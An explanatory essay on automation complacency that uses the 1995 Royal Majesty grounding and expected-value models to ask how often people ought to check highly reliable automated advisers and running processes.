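# How much to check a highly reliable automated adviser

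## Automated advice, human checking and the idea of complacency

In human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, automation complacency means checking an automated system too little, typically after it has worked well for a long time. Accident investigators and researchers have used the idea to explain errors on flight decks, on ships' bridges and in control rooms. The dispute over complacency is largely about how much checking would have been enough, which is hard to determine.

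### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket. Its officers thought the ship was some 17 miles away, in the traffic lanes to Boston. Nobody died or was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

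About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable connection to its GPS antenna separated. The NTSB could not establish why, but the cable lay where people could kick it or trip over it, and someone had painted it at least twice. Without satellite data, the GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, with no correction for wind or current. The unit chirped for one second and then displayed the small letters "DR" and "SOL" on a three-inch-high screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to detect that mark. The autopilot kept steering by an estimate that grew less accurate every hour as the wind and sea pushed the ship west, and nobody noticed for about 34 hours.

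The ship carried a second position receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land. It showed the true position when the master finally had someone look at it. Two officers testified that they had compared the receivers during the voyage. One of them said their positions differed by about a mile on the last afternoon, which is hard to reconcile with where the ship must have been. The third officer said he regarded Loran-C as a backup, so he did not use it to verify the GPS. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been making deliberate cross-checks.

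The officers did things that resembled checking. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on the chart by hand, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plot always agreed with the display. They also relied on an alarm set to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed inputs, so the alarm could not have sounded. On the last evening, one officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes because it appeared when and where he expected. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. Soon after his relief took over, the lookouts reported high red lights, which ships in the traffic lanes do not normally see. The relief acknowledged the report but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but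 told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A lookout then reported blue and white water ahead, and again the relief acknowledged the report but did nothing.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge first, followed by the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design of the equipment and the procedures for using it, and the last officer's failure to act on what the lookouts told him. The investigators explained the overreliance by noting that the GPS had performed reliably for three and a half years, so the officers may have come to believe that the old practice of using two independent sources was no longer necessary.

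That belief was wrong on this voyage, but hindsight makes it difficult to judge whether it was unreasonable when the ship sailed. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, examined the same events from the crew's perspective to find out how the automation had shaped the officers' understanding of what was happening. They argued that automation changes the nature of the work, and that promises of fewer errors and a lighter workload don't account for this.

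### Aids, checks and errors

The same situation arises outside seafaring. A machine (the aid) gives a person a recommendation, an alert, a diagnosis or a finished piece of work, and it is nearly always right. The person can accept the output or check it first. A check is any effort to find out whether a particular output is right before relying on it. Checks take time, and the person has other work to do. Because errors are rare, most checks find none.

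An aid's reliability is the share of its outputs that are right, and its error rate is the share that are wrong. If an aid is 99 per cent reliable and a reviewer sees 1,000 of its outputs, ten are wrong. A reviewer who catches four of them has missed 60 per cent of the aid's errors (the conditional miss rate), but only 0.6 per cent of the outputs that go forward are wrong (the final error rate). Both figures describe the same work, but quoted alone, the first makes the reviewer look close to useless and the second makes the arrangement look excellent.

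People who rely on an aid can make two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no alert, and a commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice. The Royal Majesty's officers made both. They suspected nothing because no alarm sounded, and they followed a track that the machine had drawn in the wrong place. Researchers usually discuss these errors under the heading of automation bias, which means using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The much-cited review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) argues that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention plays the central part in both.

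Checking also differs depending on whether the person watches a running process or reviews separate recommendations. A ship's officer or a plant operator watches a process in which things can go wrong at any moment. A check is a glance at an instrument, so the natural measure is how often the person looks. A late glance may still catch a problem in time, as one look at the Loran-C would have done for most of that last day. A radiologist who reads scans that software has already marked, or a programmer who accepts or rejects machine-written code, handles outputs one by one. The natural measure is then the share of outputs the person checks, and a missed error may never come up again. Much of the early work on complacency concerned watching, while a good deal of present-day automated advice calls for reviewing, so the findings do not always apply.

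### Why people are left with the watching

Bainbridge (1983) described the predicament of such officers in *Ironies of Automation*, twelve years before the grounding. She observed that designers tend to think of the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and with monitoring the automated ones.

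People are bad at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for longer than about half an hour. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and must be left to an automatic alarm. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm is not working, and operators will not monitor equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes try to force attention by making operators keep a log. She noted that this does not help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hourly fixes on the Royal Majesty fit this description very closely.

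Bainbridge also questioned whether operators are competent to check the computer. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She cited one study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

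The vigilance argument applies to people who watch for long periods. It is less clear how far it applies to a reviewer who has to do something with each item. The competence argument applies to both. Both arguments fit poorly with the term "complacency", which suggests that the person could have kept a better watch but did not bother.

### From incident reports to a working definition

The term "complacency" entered research from reports of accidents and near misses. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, defined it as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption ...". *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, still opened with that wording more than four decades after the system began. The definition combines a feeling, a lapse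 in behaviour and a judgement that the person's assumption was unjustified. Most of the difficulty is in that judgement. An officer who assumes that a GPS is working after three and a half good years has some justification, but the definition doesn't specify how much is enough.

In 1981 Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who worked on cockpit automation, asked whether the term "complacency" was of any use to air safety. He described it as a "low index of suspicion" and called for experiments to move past loose definitions and find what produces the behaviour. Some later work treated complacency as a disposition. Gawron recounts that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built a 20-item questionnaire to measure people's potential for complacency, with items such as whether cash machines save time compared with a bank teller. The questionnaire records attitudes towards machines in general, but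 not whether anyone looked at an instrument. Other researchers put people in front of simulated equipment and counted the failures they missed.

By 2010 there were enough such studies for Parasuraman and Manzey to extract a working definition of complacency with three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less often than "some standard or optimal value", and the shortfall has an observable effect on the system's performance, usually a fault that the person misses or catches very late. The definition no longer includes self-satisfaction. This is an improvement because researchers can count glances and missed faults but can only guess at a state of mind.

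The middle part is ambiguous. "Some standard" could be a professional rule, such as the seaman's practice of never trusting a single source of position. It could also be the amount of checking people did before the automation arrived, or the amount needed to catch every fault. "Optimal" implies a calculation that weighs the effort of checking against the harm of missing an error. The same person can be checking too little by one of these measures and too much by another. A reviewer who opens one output in twenty is complacent under a rule to check everything, but may be checking more than is optimal if errors are rare and easy to fix. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that complacency should be judged only against the calculated optimum, and that experimenters had seldom worked it out.

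Requiring an observable effect also means, oddly, that the same habit can count as complacency on one voyage and not on another. An officer who ignored the Loran-C on every crossing would not count as complacent while the GPS was working, because there was nothing to miss, but would count as complacent on the voyage when the cable came loose.

### The folk-model dispute

Some critics wanted to abandon the concept of complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a "folk model", a piece of everyday psychology that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that they cannot be falsified, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They proposed studying what people do and saying less about their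 mental states.

SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety, illustrates the charge of relabelling by listing what authors have equated complacency with, including overconfidence, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness (roughly, losing track of what is going on). Critics say none of these explains how vigilance fails. The entry also objects that complacency is supposed to mean looking too seldom, but a missed signal does not prove that anyone did so, because detection also depends on how clearly the signal stands out and how much evidence the person wants before acting. The Royal Majesty is a good example, because its officers read their coordinates from the GPS unit every hour and still did not take in the warning letters beside them. They may have looked at the Loran-C too seldom, but that does not describe well how they missed the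 warning on the GPS.

In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the related concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against criticism. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, model them computationally, and distinguish them from performance. They also denied that the concepts are unfalsifiable. This is a good answer for those three concepts, but trust is related to complacency, not the same as it. Calling someone complacent implies that they trust the machine too much, a judgement that researchers don't need to make when they measure trust.

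The argument continues. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, argued that the 2010 model is circular, because it links complacency to a loss of situation awareness and each can then be used to explain the other. He also worried that courts and inquests now hear practitioners accused of losing situation awareness as though it were an established cause. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, a commentary on what they call the fade of the discipline, cited the 2004 critique against the field. A reply, *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), accused them of cherry-picking and argued that other researchers had long ago debunked the critique's case against situation awareness. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, continued to object to treating people as components of a work system.

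The critics seem to be right about the incident-report definition, because an analyst using it can find complacency behind almost any missed signal. Their case against the 2010 definition is weaker, provided that the researcher sets in advance how often a person should look, and why. The results may then show that the person looked often enough and was not complacent. If the researcher sets no such standard, the critics' complaint about falsifiability holds, because no result could count against the charge of complacency.

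The main views differ on how much checking should be expected. Researchers who regard complacency as a real failing hold that people who use reliable automation while doing other work check it less than the task requires, and that experiments show they miss faults as a result. Moray and those who follow him hold that when errors are rare and checking takes substantial time or effort, a sensible person checks rarely, and that even a good policy will miss an occasional error. A third group accepts that checking rarely can be sensible for the checker, but objects that a missed error often harms somebody else, such as a passenger or a patient, who had no say in how much checking was enough.

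## When a check is worth its cost: the expected-value model

Calling a reviewer complacent implies that more checking would have been better. The usual test compares the expected values of different checking policies. A policy's expected value is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A calculation that uses this comparison to find the best amount of checking is a normative model. It gives researchers a standard for judging people's actual checking, which the 2010 definition of complacency did not specify. The calculation takes one form for separate recommendations and another for a running process, and the two can give different answers for very reliable machines.

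### One recommendation

Suppose a reviewer receives a recommendation from an aid with error rate p. A check costs c, which includes the reviewer's time and effort and any other work the reviewer gives up. An uncaught error causes a loss L, measured in the same units as c. L is the harm the error causes minus what it would have cost to correct on the spot. It includes harm to everyone, though the reviewer may bear only part of it. A check can miss an error, so the catch rate d is the probability that a check finds an error when there is one.

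A reviewer who accepts the recommendation unchecked loses p × L on average. A reviewer who checks it pays c for certain, plus p × (1 − d) × L for the errors that the check misses. Checking is therefore cheaper when

p × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. Dividing both sides by d × L gives a threshold for the aid's error rate, c / (d × L), above which a check is worth its cost.

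Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds 80 per cent of errors, and an uncaught error loses 500 minutes (about a working day). The threshold error rate is then 2 / (0.8 × 500), or 0.5 per cent. The reviewer should therefore check every output from an aid that is 98 per cent reliable and none from one that is 99.9 per cent reliable. Over 1,000 outputs, the minutes spent on checks and lost to uncaught errors are as follows.

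| | 98% reliable aid | 99.9% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the aid | 20 | 1 |
| Cost of checking nothing | 10,000 | 500 |
| Cost of checking everything | 2,000 for checks + 2,000 for missed errors = 4,000 | 2,000 for checks + 100 for missed errors = 2,100 |
| Cheaper policy | check everything | check nothing |
| Conditional miss rate under that policy | 20% | 100% |
| Final error rate under that policy | 0.4% | 0.1% |

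The sensible reviewer with the better aid misses every error, but passes on only a quarter as many errors as the other reviewer, and the total cost is an eighth as large. A conditional miss rate of 100 per cent therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is checking too little.

Whether to check depends heavily on L, the harm from an uncaught error, which is often the hardest number to estimate. For the 99.9 per cent aid, checking is worthwhile once L exceeds 2,500 minutes, or about five working days. Two people who agree about everything else could estimate L on either side of that threshold, so one would check everything and the other nothing.

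Checking can also do damage, because reviewers sometimes reject advice that was right. Suppose the reviewer wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the correct recommendations that they check, at a cost of 50 minutes each. This adds about half a minute to the average cost of a check, and the condition becomes

p × 0.8 × 500 > 2 + (1 − p) × 0.01 × 50

which raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.62 per cent. The change is small here, but if the reviewer overrides 5 per cent of correct advice, the threshold rises to about 1.1 per cent. Wrongful overrides matter most with very reliable aids, since nearly everything the reviewer sees is correct. Someone who checked 1,000 outputs of the 99.9 per cent aid and wrongly rejected 1 per cent of the good ones would spoil about ten correct recommendations, and would on average catch less than one error.

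### Why the answer is all or nothing

It may seem natural to compromise with a very reliable aid by checking, say, one output in ten. If the outputs are identical as far as the reviewer can tell, this is never better than the best of the two extremes. Let s be the share of outputs that the reviewer checks. The average cost per output is

p × L + s × (c − p × d × L)

This is linear in s. If the bracket is negative, every check saves money, so the reviewer should check everything. If it is positive, every check wastes money, so the reviewer should check nothing. If it is zero, the share checked makes no difference.

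The statistician W. Edwards Deming reached the same result for factories that inspect incoming parts. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter from the consultancy SPC for Excel, retells two examples from his book *Out of the Crisis*. In the first, a television manufacturer tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Only 0.015 per cent were faulty, and finding and replacing a faulty circuit in a finished set cost $30, so the break-even fault rate was 1 per cent. Each test saved less than half a cent in repairs on average, so the company lost nearly 30 cents per circuit, or almost $18 on each television, which contained 60 circuits. In the second, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, the same error rate as the aid above that was not worth checking. But the break-even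 rate here was one in 2,000, so the store did best to check every transaction.

Deming's rule assumes that every fault comes to light, which is often untrue of automated advice. The manufacturer tests the finished product before shipping it, so it always discovers a faulty part and can look up the repair cost. A wrong diagnosis or a flaw in a program may not come to light for years, if ever. The rule still holds in such cases, but the reviewer has to guess the value of L.

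### When partial checking makes sense

Real reviewers usually check some outputs and skip others. The most common justification is that outputs differ. Suppose the reviewer can recognise one output in twenty as a difficult case, where the aid is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the aid is wrong on 0.05 per cent of the rest. The aid is still about 99.9 per cent reliable overall. With the earlier figures, the error rate is above the 0.5 per cent threshold for difficult cases and well below it for easy ones, so the reviewer should check all the difficult cases and none of the others. That takes 5 per cent of the effort of checking everything and catches about 41 per cent of the errors. The same reasoning applies to stakes, so a reviewer might check every recommendation that affects a large payment and let small ones through. The rule is still all or nothing within each group, so the gain depends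 on how well the reviewer can tell the groups apart.

A reviewer may also lack the time to make every worthwhile check. If the 98 per cent aid produces 1,000 outputs a day and the reviewer has 500 minutes, every check is worth making, but there is time for only 250. Each check then takes time that could go to another, so the reviewer should start with the checks that have the largest p × d × L per minute. An output left unchecked for lack of time is evidence of a shortage of reviewers, not of how diligent they are.

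The examples so far treat a check as taking a fixed two minutes, but a reviewer can often choose how closely to look. Reviewers usually find the obvious errors in the first minute and fewer errors after that. Suppose each minute of checking catches about 55 per cent of the remaining errors, which gives the same 80 per cent after two minutes. For the 98 per cent aid, the best check now lasts about 2.6 minutes and catches 88 per cent of errors. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, where the two-minute check only broke even, a check of about 52 seconds catches half the errors and is worthwhile. The error rate at which any checking becomes worthwhile falls to about 0.25 per cent, half the earlier threshold. "Never check" is therefore a less secure conclusion than it first appears, because a quick check may be worthwhile where a longer one isn't. The 99.9 per cent aid's error rate is still below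 the new threshold.

Finally, a check gives the reviewer information about the aid as well as the output. The threshold rule assumes p is known, but a reviewer who never checks won't notice if p rises. SPC for Excel cautions that a company that stops routine inspection should still inspect enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Such a check can improve later decisions, so it can be worth making even when p × d × L is less than c.

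### How often to look at a running process

An operator who watches a process faces a different problem, because an unnoticed fault goes on doing harm until somebody looks. Suppose failures occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, each unnoticed failure costs h per hour, and a look costs c and always finds a failure if there is one. If the operator looks every T hours, the looks cost c / T per hour. A failure can begin at any point between two looks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, or T / 2 hours. The total cost per hour is therefore about

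c / T + λ × h × T / 2

Longer intervals save on looks but let failures run on. The total is lowest where the two terms are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c / (λ × h))

This formula approximates an exact condition that *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on equipment maintenance, derives for failures that occur at a constant rate. The approximation holds when failures are rare compared with checks, and in the examples below the two differ by less than half a per cent. The chapter also notes that the formula has the same form as a classical one for how often a warehouse should reorder stock. Computer engineers use the same square-root rule to decide how often a long computation should save its state, since a crash destroys any work done since the last save. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) traces this use of the rule to a derivation by Young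 in 1974.

Suppose a check takes 1 minute and a failure wastes 60 minutes for every hour it goes unnoticed. If the process fails once per 100 hours, the operator should check about every 1.8 hours. If it fails once per 10,000 hours, the best interval is about 18 hours, so a hundredfold improvement in reliability justifies checking only a tenth as often.

Over 10,000 hours the worse process fails 100 times. The operator checks it about 5,480 times and finds each failure after about 55 minutes, so about 5,480 minutes are lost to checking and another 5,480 to undetected failures. The better process fails once. The operator checks it about 550 times and finds the failure after about nine hours on average, so about 550 minutes are lost to checking and another 550 to the undetected failure. A failure of the better process therefore lasts ten times longer, but the total loss is ten times smaller.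 An investigator who studied only the nine-hour failure might well conclude that the operator had grown complacent, even though the operator had followed the best possible schedule.

Under this model, the operator should therefore still look at very reliable processes sometimes, but should not check very reliable recommendations at all. The difference comes from the assumption that a failure does harm until somebody looks. If failures eventually come to light on their own, for instance because a customer complains, the harm is limited and the answer is again all or nothing: the operator should look once per calculated interval if that interval is shorter than the time a failure takes to come to light, and otherwise never look. If failures come to light after eight hours, the operator should still look at the worse process every 1.8 hours, but should never look at the better one. The better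 process's one failure loses 480 minutes, and the looks alone would take more time than that at one every 18 hours.

The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily, but on the Royal Majesty the wrong position did no harm until the ship ran aground. When harm comes at a deadline like this, a check is worth the same at any time before the deadline and almost nothing after it, so the operator needs to know where the shoals are as well as how often the GPS fails.

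Failure rates may also change over time. Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, treated checks as a continuous stream whose density could vary. When the harm is proportional to how long a failure goes unnoticed, the best checking frequency at any moment is proportional to the square root of the current failure rate. If an equipment update makes failures four times as likely for a while, the operator should check twice as often during that time.

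A lower catch rate makes a check on a single recommendation less attractive, but it means that the operator of a running process should look more often, as long as each look has an independent chance of finding the fault. If each look finds a failure with probability 0.8, the best interval for the worse process falls from 1.8 to about 1.5 hours. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves the problem for a much wider range of failure patterns, with tests that can miss faults and take time to carry out. Looking more often does not help if every look misses the fault for the same reason. This was true of the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty, so plotting every ten minutes would have made no difference.

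### Readings that go out of date

Many of the things that operators watch drift without ever failing outright. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out in 1970 how long a supervisor should wait between readings in that case. Sheridan's supervisor takes a reading, resets the controls as well as the information allows, and waits. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, explains the reasoning in plain terms. A reading is most useful when it is new. As time passes it becomes a poorer guide to the present state of the process, until the supervisor would do just as well to assume the long-run average. But each reading has a cost, and waiting longer spreads that cost over more time. If V(T) is the value of a reading at age T and C is its cost, the supervisor should take the next one at the T that makes

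V(T) − C / T

as large as possible. If value declines in a straight line with age, this again gives a square root. The rule for failures is a special case of the same trade-off.

Earlier work had relied on the sampling theorem from information theory, by which an observer can follow a varying signal by reading it at twice its highest frequency. Sheridan's model suits the question of how much checking is enough because it includes the value and cost of a reading, which the theorem leaves out.

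Moray extended the model to an operator with several instruments. A person can read only one at a time, so Moray added to the direct cost of a look the probability that another source will need attention at the same moment. He illustrated the problem with an unpublished study of radar operators' eye movements. The operators seldom looked at one board, but when they did, there was a 69 per cent chance that they would still be looking at it a second later, probably because it held a lot of information that was hard to read. During that time they could not watch the aircraft. A busy operator may therefore be right to neglect an instrument that an idle one should watch closely, and an experimenter who leaves the other tasks out of the calculation will set the standard for checking too high.

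Moray also warned that operators may come to treat a small probability as zero and stop checking the source altogether. They learn from experience when to look, and looks that never find anything give them no reason to keep looking. The operator of the better process above should look every 18 hours, or about 550 times for each failure, and might easily stop looking.

Sheridan's model prescribes what a supervisor should do, but people do not follow it exactly. *Supervisory sampling and control* reports an experiment in which people had to predict a randomly varying signal and decide when to pay for a new reading. They fell short of the best strategy in several consistent ways. Moray attributed the shortfall in experiments of this kind to people using too little information when they predict. These results don't count against the model as a standard, because a standard that everyone met could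 not distinguish good checking from bad.

### SEEV and where people actually look

The SEEV model is mainly meant to predict where people look. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, trace it to Sheridan's 1970 model, among others, and define its parts. Salience is how strongly something catches the eye. Effort is the work of moving attention to it from where the person is looking. Expectancy is how likely the person is to find new information there, and value is the importance of the task multiplied by the relevance of the information to it. In a simulation, the model moves the eye about three times a second, and each area attracts looks in proportion to its combined score.

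Expectancy, value and effort roughly correspond to p, L and c in the rule for a single recommendation. Salience has no equivalent, because a brighter light doesn't make looking at it more valuable unless the designer has reserved bright lights for important matters. The GPS warning on the Royal Majesty was very important but had very little salience. Wickens and colleagues note that SEEV can also be used normatively, to identify where a person should look to gather the most important information. Skilled operators come closer to that pattern than less skilled ones.

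The model describes attention well. Wickens and Sebok tested it against records of where pilots looked in a realistic automated 747 cockpit, and its predictions correlated with the distribution of attention at 0.85. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) built it into NASA software that simulates an operator's attention. But a high correlation shows only that pilots divided their looks among the instruments roughly as the model predicts, not that they looked often enough. If every pilot had looked at every instrument half as often, the shares would have been the same.

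It can also be hard to decide which features of behaviour belong in the standard. Wickens and colleagues pooled experiments in which people could either continue a task or switch to another, and found that they stayed with the current task about 60 per cent of the time. Breaking off to check an aid is also a switch. If people are reluctant to switch because it takes real effort, that effort belongs in c and some of the missed checks are justified, but if the reluctance is mere inertia, the missed checks count as errors. Whether an experimenter finds complacency can therefore depend on which explanation they adopt.

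### Choosing between a person and a machine

Expected values can also help a designer decide who should do the watching. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set out a criterion for assigning a failure-detection task to a human or to a machine. The designer needs the probability that each will miss a failure and the probability that each will raise a false alarm. The other inputs are the same for both: how common failures are, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. In the simplest case, where only errors have a cost, each candidate's average cost is

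(probability of failure × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (probability of no failure × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

and the designer chooses the lower one. Suppose a person misses 20 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal cases, while a machine misses only 5 per cent but raises false alarms in 3 per cent. If a miss costs 500 minutes and a false alarm 50, the machine is the better choice when more than about 1.3 per cent of cases are failures. Below that, its extra false alarms cost more than its extra detections save. A machine can thus be much better than a person at finding failures and still be the worse choice for finding rare ones.

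These inputs cover the results of decisions but leave out the person's time. If the person needs two minutes per case and the machine needs almost none, the machine is the better choice in this example however rare failures are. The method can also compare modes of automation, and a designer could treat a person checking a machine as another candidate with its own miss and false-alarm rates. But the pair's miss rate depends on how often the person checks, so the designer has to decide that before making the comparison.

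### Criteria other than expected value

All these models average over many cases, and some people have good reason to reject averages. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. One alternative is to set a limit on errors and do the least checking that stays within it. For example, a fault in a hospital's standby generator stays hidden until someone tests the generator or the power goes out. *Inspection Policies* treats finding the testing interval with the lowest expected cost as a separate problem from finding the longest interval that keeps the probability of a dead generator during a power cut below a set limit.

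With the limit, the time between tests depends more strongly on reliability. If the limit is 0.1 per cent, a machine that fails once per 100 hours needs a test about every 12 minutes, and one that fails once per 10,000 hours needs a test about every 20 hours. That is a hundredfold increase, whereas the expected-value rule lengthens the interval only tenfold, from 1.8 to 18 hours. Someone who insists on a fixed level of safety will therefore test an unreliable machine much more often than the expected-value rule requires, but may test a very reliable one slightly less often.

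A limit on the final error rate can also justify partial checking of identical outputs. If a manager requires a rate of no more than 0.05 per cent from the 99.9 per cent reliable aid, the reviewer must check 62.5 per cent of outputs. For every 1,000 outputs, this takes 1,250 minutes and prevents an average of half an error, so each prevented error takes 2,500 minutes of checking. That may be reasonable if an error could kill someone. It is harder to defend if the manager also accepts that an error does as much harm as losing 500 minutes.

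Another alternative is minimax, which means choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad. Keller gave a minimax schedule of checks for cases where the probability of failure is unknown. For separate recommendations, the result depends on how the worst case is defined. If the reviewer knows nothing about the error rate, the worst case is an aid that is always wrong, and the reviewer should check every output however good the aid's record looks. If the worst case is a single bad outcome, a fallible check doesn't remove it, because the reviewer may check and still miss the error, losing 502 minutes instead of the 500 lost without checking. A minimax rule becomes more useful when the reviewer can put an upper limit on the error rate. If the reviewer knows that the aid is wrong no more than 0.3 per cent of the time, then with the original time figures and no wrongful overrides, even the most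 cautious reviewer can leave it unchecked.

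## The view that checking rarely is rational

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki responded to experiments that had inferred complacency mainly from the number of automation failures people missed. They argued that every check of the automation takes time from the operator's other tasks. If the automation hardly ever fails, most checks find nothing, whereas checking a task that needs constant correction is nearly always useful. The best strategy is therefore to check the reliable system rarely. Even a person who follows this strategy will miss some faults that come and go between checks, so a missed fault does not prove complacency. Moray returned to the subject in 2003.

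A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a fault shows on a panel for one minute, a missed fault wastes an hour, and each look takes two seconds from other work. The operator looks at irregular moments, x times an hour on average, and so misses a share e^(−x/60) of the faults. If λ faults occur per hour, the total cost in seconds per hour is

2x + 3,600 × λ × e^(−x/60)

This is lowest when the share missed equals 1 / (30λ). The rarer the faults, the larger the share that the best strategy misses.

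| | One fault per hour | One fault per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best average interval between looks | 18 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Share of faults missed | 3.3% | 33% |
| Faults in 100 hours | 100 | 10 |
| Faults missed in 100 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The better machine has a tenth as many faults, so an operator who misses the same number of faults on it misses ten times the share. If faults occur less often than once every 30 hours, the operator's best policy is never to check, which means missing all of them.

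### Complacent, eutactic and sceptical

Moray (2003) named three kinds of monitoring. An operator who looks at a source less often than the optimum is complacent, one who looks more often is sceptical, and one who looks at the optimal rate is eutactic (spelled "eutectic" in the article's title). To apply these labels, an experimenter has to record how often the operator looks, usually with an eye tracker, and calculate the optimal rate. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) attempted that calculation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*.

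Checking too often also does harm, though discussions of complacency rarely consider operators who do this. A pilot who keeps glancing at a reliable autopilot has less time to look for other aircraft. If a collision followed, an investigator would probably blame poor lookout and might never ask whether the pilot had been watching the autopilot too closely.

Moray and Inagaki also objected on practical grounds that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted by Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy). If a designer gives one person more displays than anyone can watch, some will go unwatched whatever that person's attitude.

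This argument shows that a count of missed faults cannot prove an operator was complacent, but the same count cannot prove that the operator was eutactic (checking at the optimal rate) either. Someone who checks rarely may have judged the risk well, judged it badly, or not thought about it. Aerossurance describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a human-factors consultant, to replace the label "complacency" with two questions: whether the person perceived the risk, and whether they were willing to accept it. One of its examples is a near miss on a British railway line near Doncaster in May 2015. A track team walked back to work after lunch with trains still running, because they had walked the other way earlier without trouble. The team agreed that complacency had played a part, and they were right, because one safe walk is very weak evidence that a line is safe and being hit by a train is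 likely to be fatal.

### The sampling theorem and Senders's gauges

Moray used the sampling theorem to calculate an optimal rate of checking. Any varying signal is a mixture of waves of different frequencies, and the highest of these frequencies is, for this purpose, the signal's bandwidth. Reading the signal at slightly more than twice its bandwidth is enough to reconstruct the whole curve. If a pointer's fastest wave completes one cycle every ten seconds, reading it slightly more often than every five seconds is enough. Reading more often than that adds no information, while reading less often can miss a swing.

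John Senders, an engineering psychologist, applied this to people in 1964. He recorded where trained observers looked as they watched a set of gauges and reported when a pointer passed a limit. Each pointer moved irregularly, some much faster than others. The observers looked more often at the faster gauges, and the frequency of their looks rose roughly linearly with bandwidth. They learned the bandwidths by watching.

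The line was less steep than the theorem requires because observers looked at the slow gauges somewhat more often than necessary and at the fast ones less often. The extra looks at slow gauges may occur because people forget a reading after a while and have to take it again. Observers may look less at fast gauges because they can often see which way the pointer is moving and how quickly, and taking in speed as well as position halves the number of readings the theorem requires.

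The theorem also shows when a job is impossible. Suppose four gauges have bandwidths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 cycles per second. Together they need 1.5 looks per second. If each look takes half a second, the observer spends three quarters of the time looking and can keep up. If the gauges are harder to read and each look takes a full second, the observer would need 1.5 seconds of looking for every second. The observer will then certainly miss signals, and whoever designed the panel is responsible.

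### Why the theorem is a doubtful standard

Senders could state the bandwidths exactly because he had generated the signals. Outside the laboratory this is seldom possible. A ship's position, a patient's condition or the pressure in a reactor has no fixed highest frequency, and conditions alter how fast it changes. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation Under Uncertainty* (Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta, 2021) gives the example of strong, turbulent wind, in which a driver needs to look at the road more often to know where the car is in its lane. Sudden faults are harder still, because they make the signal jump, and a jump contains frequencies without limit, so strictly speaking no finite rate of looking satisfies the theorem.

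The theorem also applies to a different task from the operator's. It gives the readings needed to redraw the whole curve, using readings from both before and after each moment, while a live operator has only the earlier ones. But the operator usually needs to know only whether the pointer has left the safe range. The operator can safely leave a pointer unread for a while if it is in the middle of a wide range, but has to watch it near the edge. In Jaime Carbonell's 1960s model of instrument monitoring, the time between looks depends on how close the last reading was to the limit.

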